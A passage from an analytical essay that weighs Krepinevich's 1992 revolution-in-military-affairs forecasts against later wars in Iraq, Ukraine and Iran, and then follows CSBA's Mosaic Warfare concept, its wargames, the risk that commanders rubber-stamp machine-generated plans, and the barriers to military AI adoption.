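One objection to O'Hanlon is that a revolution can come from combining ordinary technologies in new ways. He anticipated this in 2000 and answered that each of Krepinevich's ten historical revolutions had involved at least one major new weapon. By 2018 he had conceded part of the point. He had looked at technologies one by one and missed what happened when small, cheap computers went into many machines. He had also failed to foresee how vulnerable those computers would make the forces that depended on them.

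### Verdicts from Krepinevich and CSBA

Krepinevich did not think the revolution was complete either. He wrote *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* for Issues in Science and Technology just after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The share of bombs that were precision weapons had risen from 7 percent in Iraq in 1991 to about 30 percent in Yugoslavia in 1999, 60 percent in Afghanistan and 70 percent in Iraq in 2003. The time between finding a target and attacking it had fallen from days to hours, and sometimes minutes.

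He still thought these wars resembled the Second World War more than a new kind of warfare. Iraq had old tanks and no air support, which made it weaker in some ways than the German army of 1940. The bombing in Afghanistan reminded him of 1972, when small numbers of American advisers used air power to help stop an offensive by North Vietnam, a much stronger enemy. He also complained that the Pentagon was putting curiously little effort into long-range strike aircraft, even though air bases near likely war zones were becoming more vulnerable.

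CSBA's slightly different figures suggest how the old way of bombing became more efficient. In 1991, 8 percent of more than 230,000 munitions were guided. In 2003, about 65 percent of fewer than 28,000 were. That works out to roughly 18,000 guided munitions in each war. The guided share rose steeply because the United States used about 200,000 fewer unguided ones.

In 2011 CSBA published *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* by Barry Watts, a former Air Force officer. According to his biography in *Evolution of Precision Strike*, he had served two tours in the Office of Net Assessment, where the idea he was judging came from. Planners in the 1990s had expected several powers to have precision weapons and sensors, but the CSBA (2011) announcement of the study quotes him saying that this had "not unfolded as most observers expected". CSBA's *Precision Strike* likewise notes that war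 games of that period often assumed long-distance duels between two reconnaissance-strike complexes, but that no such duel had taken place.

Watts moved the predicted date of the main changes to 2040–2050. He expected American dependence on satellites and computer networks to become a serious weakness, and he thought aircraft carriers might not survive near a well-armed enemy. Better sensors could erode the advantages of stealth. Large ground forces, ports and bases would become easy targets, and sending forces overseas in the traditional way might become too costly. CSBA listed the same five changes in its 2010 report to the Office of Net Assessment and guessed that the US military would have to start adapting between 2025 and 2030.

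### The forecasts against the record

Krepinevich forecast a tenfold gain in the effectiveness of whole forces. Guided bombs achieved a gain of that size. After the Gulf War, a Defense Science Board task force cited by CSBA estimated that a guided munition was twelve to twenty times as effective as an unguided one for each target destroyed. But nobody has shown such a gain for an army or a navy, and accurate bombs don't help when the target is hidden.

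The 1992 assessment predicted that the transition would end by about 2012. This was wrong by CSBA's own account. In 2010, CSBA expected war to change more by 2050 than it had since the early 1990s.

Tanks and crewed aircraft have outlasted the forecast that such "sunset systems" would decline. The US Army tried to replace much of its armor with lighter vehicles that would rely on information for protection. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended canceling the vehicles, partly because experience in Iraq and Afghanistan made him doubt that information could make up for armor in close fighting. Drones took over important jobs from crewed aircraft, but O'Hanlon found in 2018 that they had generally not displaced older systems. *Wars Are Hard to Win* (2026) describes American and Israeli jets bombing Iran at will that year.

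Events involving ships and satellites have matched the forecast more closely. In a 2002 exercise, a retired Marine general playing an Iran-like enemy sank sixteen American ships at the outset. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 35,000 fragments in orbit. These were both tests, but the 2026 Iran war provided wartime evidence on ships and bases. Talmadge and Karlin (2026) argue in *The end of the American way of war* that it undermined the belief that American surface ships and forward bases were safe from attack.

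Krepinevich ranked Germany, Japan and the European Union first among possible new competitors, but none of them became a military rival. CSBA's *The Globalization of Precision Strike* reports Watts's finding that for two decades only the United States could use reconnaissance and precision strike in distant theaters. China, which Krepinevich ranked lower, was a better guess. By 2010 it was testing a ballistic missile meant to hit aircraft carriers.

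Krepinevich's concept of the "Streetfighter State" has held up best. After 2001, US enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan avoided battles they would lose and fought as insurgents. These wars took up so much attention that by 2008 few American officials were thinking about military revolutions.

The war in Ukraine supports Krepinevich's expectation that businesses would lead in technology. According to the Foreign Affairs essay *The Illusion of Readiness* (2026), no earlier war had seen such broad and effective use of commercial equipment, including satellites, autonomous systems and AI software.

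The forecast that striking a state's center of gravity would bring quick victory has done badly. American and allied forces still had to invade Iraq in 2003, and then faced years of insurgency. The 2026 conflict with Iran was a closer test because the attackers relied on air power. Israel hacked traffic cameras in Tehran to track and kill the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which showed that the attackers could hit even the country's most protected target. Yet the conflict was still going on in June, three months after an Iranian strike on a Saudi air base.

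### Finders, hiders and cheap drones

Militaries are better at finding targets than they were in 1991. In Ukraine, small units fly drones carrying explosives into individual vehicles and soldiers. Some drones now use AI to recognize a target and keep flying toward it after jamming has cut their link to the operator. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called this "affordable precision" in a speech reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (Harper, 2026). He said that a new Russian recruit might live only 20 to 30 minutes after reaching certain parts of the front, though this is one general's figure for the worst places and not an average.

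Troops can still hide, however. *Wars Are Hard to Win* describes the battlefield's new transparency as partial, sporadic and always open to challenge. Both armies jam signals, and troops who stay under cover are harder to find than those who move.

Better sensors have produced stalemate in Ukraine instead of the quick victories Krepinevich hoped for, possibly because an attacker has to leave cover and gather forces to break through, which makes those forces easier to see and hit. When both sides have good sensors and cheap precision weapons, the defender has the advantage. *The Illusion of Readiness* compares the resulting trenches, static fronts and wide no man's land to the First World War.

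CSBA had raised this possibility in 2010, when one of its analysts compared the years of American dominance to the German victories of 1870–71, in which an army with modern weapons beat opponents who had not yet mastered them. By 1914 both sides had mastered them, and the Western Front became a stalemate. CSBA added that a similar stalemate would require both sides to keep their sensors and networks working. In Ukraine, neither side has destroyed the other's.

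Precision weapons have spread beyond rich states. Mahnken (2011), in *Weapons*, was already describing their spread to other countries and to armed groups. In the 2026 war, American and allied defenses shot down more than 6,000 Iranian drones, but dozens or perhaps hundreds still hit infrastructure in Arab states, according to JINSA's *What the Iran War Shows About the Future of Warfighting*. Some hit American military sites and killed Americans. In March 2026 the United States also lost an E-3 radar aircraft, one of its air force's main means of finding targets, while it was parked in the open on a Saudi base about 700 kilometers from Iran. The Lowy Institute's *The military learning deficit in the West* points out that the US Air Force had years of warning from Ukraine.

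The technology has spread, though later than Krepinevich expected and in cheaper forms. Whether it has revolutionized war is harder to say. A stalemate doesn't rule out a revolution in his sense, which need not favor either side. Laird (2026), in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, reports that even O'Hanlon now talks about a "close fight revolution", although O'Hanlon also sees limits to how far drones can replace maneuver. Biddle's argument also remains credible, since dispersion and cover still keep soldiers alive. The case against Biddle would be much stronger if skilled troops using all the old methods still could not advance against drones. The war in Ukraine doesn't settle this, because neither army has consistently fought that way.

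Krepinevich's most alarming forecast, that equally matched rivals would be tempted to strike each other's networks first, remains untested. Ukraine and Russia lack large numbers of the most advanced weapons. AEI's *The Future of War* expects a war between the United States and China to open quite differently, with each side's stealth aircraft getting through the other's air defenses.

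## How CSBA carried the argument over to autonomy and AI

CSBA's work on autonomous weapons began in wargames for the Office of Net Assessment. The office had sponsored the games since 1995, building on a 1993 concept paper by Michael Vickers, and CSBA joined as a subcontractor in late 1996. *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series* (Vickers and Martinage, 2001) describes nine major games set around 2025–2030 against a power modeled on a rising China. In the games, highly autonomous aircraft had taken over much of the scouting and bombing, and only a quarter of the main combat vehicles in the heaviest American ground units had crews.

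By 2014 the Pentagon wanted a "third offset strategy", a technological edge to make up for rivals' advantages, as nuclear weapons and then precision weapons had done against the Soviet Union. Robert Martinage told Small Wars Journal that rivals now had their own reconnaissance-strike networks. *Toward a New Offset Strategy* (Martinage 2014) proposed a global surveillance and strike network that would rely heavily on uncrewed aircraft and submarines. Pentagon officials suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine that Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary in charge of the offset effort, had strongly influenced its analysis.

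### Decision Maneuver

In a 2019 essay, Clark, Patt and Schramm of CSBA complained that the third offset had concentrated on AI and autonomous systems but not on how they could change the way forces fight. Their example was Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret images from drones and satellites. Maven made this work faster and more accurate but did not change mission planning or targeting. Krepinevich had made much the same complaint about the French army of 1940.

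The essay's title calls "Decision Maneuver" the next revolution in military affairs. Software would quickly combine and recombine small units for attacks, while jamming and cyber operations hid the units' actions. The enemy would face more threats than its commanders could sort out in time. Clark and colleagues thought this would require new forces and a new way of commanding them, because human staffs take too long to plan for so many separate units.

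### How Mosaic Warfare would work

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) turned this idea into a design that CSBA could test. The concept came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which also paid for the study. Dan Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office that announced the concept in 2017, so the study was not an outside evaluation.

Mosaic Warfare starts by splitting up expensive units. A destroyer carries its own sensors, weapons and commanders. Instead of three destroyers, the US Navy might send one frigate and several uncrewed vessels, each with only one or two functions. The authors wanted to replace only part of the military this way. For their wargames, they moved about $100 billion of a projected $2.3 trillion procurement budget for 2019–2035 into such units.

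No human staff could easily manage so many pieces, so the authors proposed "human command and machine control". Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar on a defended coast. The commander types in the task, with its location, timing, priority and acceptable risk, and estimates the enemy's strength. The control system identifies the units it can reach by radio, and the commander chooses which to make available.

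The system then requests "bids" from those units, much as a ride-hailing app looks for a driver. A drone that is near the radar and has a suitable jammer would make a good bid, and a distant ship would make a poor one. The system uses the bids to assemble one or more courses of action, plans that specify which units do which tasks and how. It would test them in simulation before showing them to the commander, who either accepts one or changes the task and runs the process again. Staff officers would send out the resulting orders at first, but the system might later do so itself.

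A unit cut off by jamming carries on with its task, using its own sensors and predicting what the other units are doing. The control system also divides a large force into cells, each under a commander who can still communicate with its units. Some of these commanders would be very junior and have hardly any staff.

The aim is to confuse enemy commanders. The military theorist John Boyd divided decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Clark and colleagues thought the spread of military and commercial sensors would make it almost impossible to stop an enemy from observing American forces, so they concentrated on orientation. An enemy might see every drone and still not know what the group was about to do, because the same drone could be a sensor, a decoy or a radio relay.

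### What changed after 1992

Mosaic Warfare keeps the 1992 argument that new technology needs new concepts and organization. Krepinevich had suggested organizing forces by function instead of by service. Clark and colleagues would replace separate commanders for land, sea and air with commanders who each control a mixed force. They also shared his view that the Pentagon cannot write exact requirements for weapons while their use is still changing. They wanted the Pentagon to test new systems in simulations and experiments first.

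*Mosaic Warfare* rejects the dependable theater-wide network that network-centric warfare had relied on. It argues that the Pentagon's attempts to build one failed partly because planners chose a command structure first and then demanded communications to support it. The paper reverses this order by having commanders control whichever units they can communicate with. This also makes the force less vulnerable to the attacks on networks that Krepinevich had expected.

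CSBA also moved away from Krepinevich's goal of blinding the enemy. Its 2020 design still includes jamming, but CSBA assumed that the enemy would see a good deal, so the design is meant to make what the enemy sees hard to interpret.

This could make a first strike less tempting, because a force that keeps working after losing contact with headquarters resembles the protected networks in the earlier example. But Clark and colleagues also saw a danger in the confusion they wanted to create, since an enemy might mistake a puzzling deployment for weakness or preparation for an attack, and strike first. They therefore wanted to keep familiar ships and troop formations alongside the new units in peacetime.

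### How much came from the 1992 assessment

The 1992 assessment influenced Mosaic Warfare indirectly at best. None of Mosaic Warfare's 106 footnotes cites the assessment. They do cite a later report by Krepinevich on naval competition, a 1994 article on revolutions in military affairs, and Martinage's 2014 report, which supplied much of the history of earlier revolutions. Clark and colleagues supported their claim that concepts matter more than technology alone with an earlier CSBA study that Clark had co-written and Clayton Christensen's research on business innovation.

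The links to the earlier CSBA work are stronger. Krepinevich's old office produced the paper behind the 20XX games, and Martinage thanked Krepinevich for comments on the 2014 report. So the 1992 ideas probably reached the Mosaic study through colleagues, but these connections don't show which ideas did.

By then the reasoning was also common outside CSBA. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, applies the idea of a revolution in military affairs to AI and warns that AI's military effect may be limited if nobody thinks carefully about how to use it. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* explicitly connects AI and autonomy to the Pentagon's 1992 warning. The Mosaic study cites that article, but only as an example of writing that overlooks how to move and supply swarms of small machines.

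Krepinevich himself gave AI less prominence. His 2023 book *The Origins of Victory* treats it as one of several technologies that could change war, along with quantum computing, synthetic biology and hypersonic weapons. Diplomatic Courier's *Targeting Victory in a Time of Change* calls this overview brief but adequate, and finds the historical cases much stronger. According to Muhammad (2024), Krepinevich still reasons in terms of the reconnaissance-strike complex in the book. Brown (2023), in *Book Review*, highlights a question that could have come from the 1992 assessment: whether new technologies can fit into existing military structures or need entirely new ones.

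The historian Richard Overy (2024) stresses in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* that rivals soon copy a successful innovation and erase its advantage, which is a difficulty for both Krepinevich and the Mosaic study. Clark and colleagues hoped for a "prolonged advantage" because they expected a force made of simple parts to adopt each new technology faster. They pointed out that Russia and the Soviet Union had fielded six generations of air defenses while the United States was developing a single fighter, the F-22. But they also said that Russia and China already use simple, modular systems more than the United States does. If the advantage comes from such systems, America's rivals may be better placed to exploit it.

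### The three wargames

CSBA tested Mosaic Warfare in three games set around 2035. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against an attempt to overthrow it. The second was a war with a regional power that had attacked American allies. In the third and hardest, players had to weaken a network of radars, missiles and air defenses in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

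Each game had two American teams of roughly equal overall strength. The Traditional team used the forces the Pentagon planned to have and wrote its plans by hand. The Mosaic team used the smaller units and a simplified version of the control system, which offered three courses of action at a time. Clark and colleagues set out to test five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
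| Commanders can trust the machine's plans | Players quickly accepted most of them | Players could not write a plan of their own |
| More complex forces will confuse the enemy | In the third game, the lower quartile of Mosaic complexity scores was above the upper quartile of Traditional ones | No enemy players to confuse |
| More simultaneous actions will overwhelm the enemy | The Mosaic team took more actions, but its lead shrank in the third game | The Mosaic team had more planners |
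| Decisions will be faster | Mosaic planning times were shorter and varied less | The Traditional team had no comparable software |
| Commanders will carry out their strategy better | In the third game, only the Mosaic team reached its objective | A scripted enemy |

In the third game, both teams planned simultaneous attacks across the western Indian Ocean. The Mosaic team began with many risky attacks, then concentrated on the main missile sites, and spread out again once it had damaged them. It reached its objectives after two of the three phases. The Traditional team lost expensive ships and aircraft early, had to attack one target after another, and was still trying to destroy missile launchers in the last phase. The Mosaic team lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and together they cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's losses.

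The complexity result is less impressive than it looks, because dividing a force into more pieces raises the score almost automatically, whether or not an enemy would be confused. The score was the natural logarithm of the number of ways to combine a sensor, a command post and a weapon from a group of units. In an invented example, three sensors, two command posts and four weapons give 24 combinations and a score of 3.2. Doubling the number of each gives 192 combinations and a score of 5.3.

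The Mosaic games had no live enemy team. The organizers scripted the enemy's moves and decided when to change the script, so the games could not show whether Mosaic Warfare harms an enemy's decisions, which is its whole purpose. The 20XX games had used live enemy teams, and in several games they targeted American satellites, which they saw as the US military's weak point. A live opponent in the Mosaic games might have looked for a similar weakness in the control system, perhaps by feeding it false information.

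The comparison between the American teams was also uneven. CSBA gave the Mosaic team more people so that more participants could try the new method, and the extra people may have helped the team plan more actions. CSBA notes that the smaller Traditional team may also have benefited, since fewer people had to agree.

A bigger problem is that CSBA changed the forces and the planning method at the same time. Players thought the machine's plans were about 85 percent finished, so they only had to adjust them, while the Traditional team had to plan from scratch. Clark and colleagues conceded that simulation software might have made the Traditional team faster. To separate the two effects, CSBA would have needed one team with Mosaic forces and a human staff, and another with traditional forces and the control system.

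The Traditional team improved in the third game without any such software. Returning players began leaving tactics to subordinate commanders, which narrowed the gap in simultaneous actions. This supports the 1992 assessment's emphasis on organization, but it also suggests that some of the Mosaic team's earlier lead had little to do with AI. As losses mounted, however, the Traditional team had to think about tactics again, and its fifth turn took so long to plan that it had no time for a sixth.

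The games also assumed that engineers had solved the four main technical problems: logistics, communications, AI control and autonomous systems. Traditional units mostly carried their own supplies, which Clark and colleagues thought reasonable because the scenarios lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles. The enemy could jam radios, but at least one Mosaic unit always had intermittent contact with its commander, and all the units' radios were compatible. Clark and colleagues were open about these assumptions and did not present the games as proof. The results suggest that such a force could be useful if it worked, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could build it.

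### Accepting the machine's plan

The finding on trust is the weakest of the five. Players tended to accept the machine's plans "without significant question or analysis", which CSBA attributed partly to the game's simple control system. A player who disliked all three plans had to change the task and ask for new ones. CSBA designed the game this way to keep commanders from falling back on familiar tactics, but players could therefore never compare the machine's plans with their own.

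Each plan came with a single usefulness score. Teams paid close attention to it, even though it did not truly measure what the force could do. When a plan combined units in an unfamiliar way, some players asked how it would work, and the system could not provide an explanation. Players accepted most plans anyway, so the games show that people will use such a system, but not that they can tell a good plan from a bad one.

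By 2026 this had become a practical concern. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing that September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene. The Mosaic games illustrate how a person can approve every decision while examining very few, although they did not test those targeting systems.

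Clark and colleagues wanted a real control system to explain its plans by showing the expected communications, a map of the movements and how much each unit mattered. But explanations take time to read, and the system's main attraction is speed. They admitted that repeatedly revising plans would use up some of the time saved. They expected commanders to check plans carefully at first and to accept them more readily as the system built up a good record. A rare but serious mistake would then be more likely to get through. The pressure to skip the checking would be strongest against an equal rival, the case in which Krepinevich had warned in 1992 of a drift toward automated engagements.

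### Why military adoption is slow

In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy called for an "AI-first" fighting force. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, examines the obstacles to that goal. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study and interviewed experts from the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities.

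Steckler found that most military AI still helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. It greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but this did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. The CSBA essay's complaint about Project Maven still applied seven years later. Drones, which a Mosaic force would need in large numbers, still relied heavily on their pilots.

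Some of the obstacles are organizational. Decades of military superiority have left the armed forces with entrenched habits and slow procedures, and Steckler doubts that they will change quickly without a threat to the country's existence. Others are industrial. Mass-producing autonomous drones would require hugely expanding manufacturing and developing replacements for Chinese components. Software-only AI tools are easier to build and spread, though they face some of the same resistance. This may help explain why AI has sped up targeting before changing the forces themselves.

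A major war with China would remove many of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but Steckler thinks it might then be too late. The military would have to redesign its doctrine, organization, training and supply system while fighting. He recommends taking more risks now in buying and trying out new systems, and modernizing testing and oversight instead of abolishing them. Careless use could kill soldiers and make war more likely, and it could slow adoption because troops will not rely on systems they do not trust.
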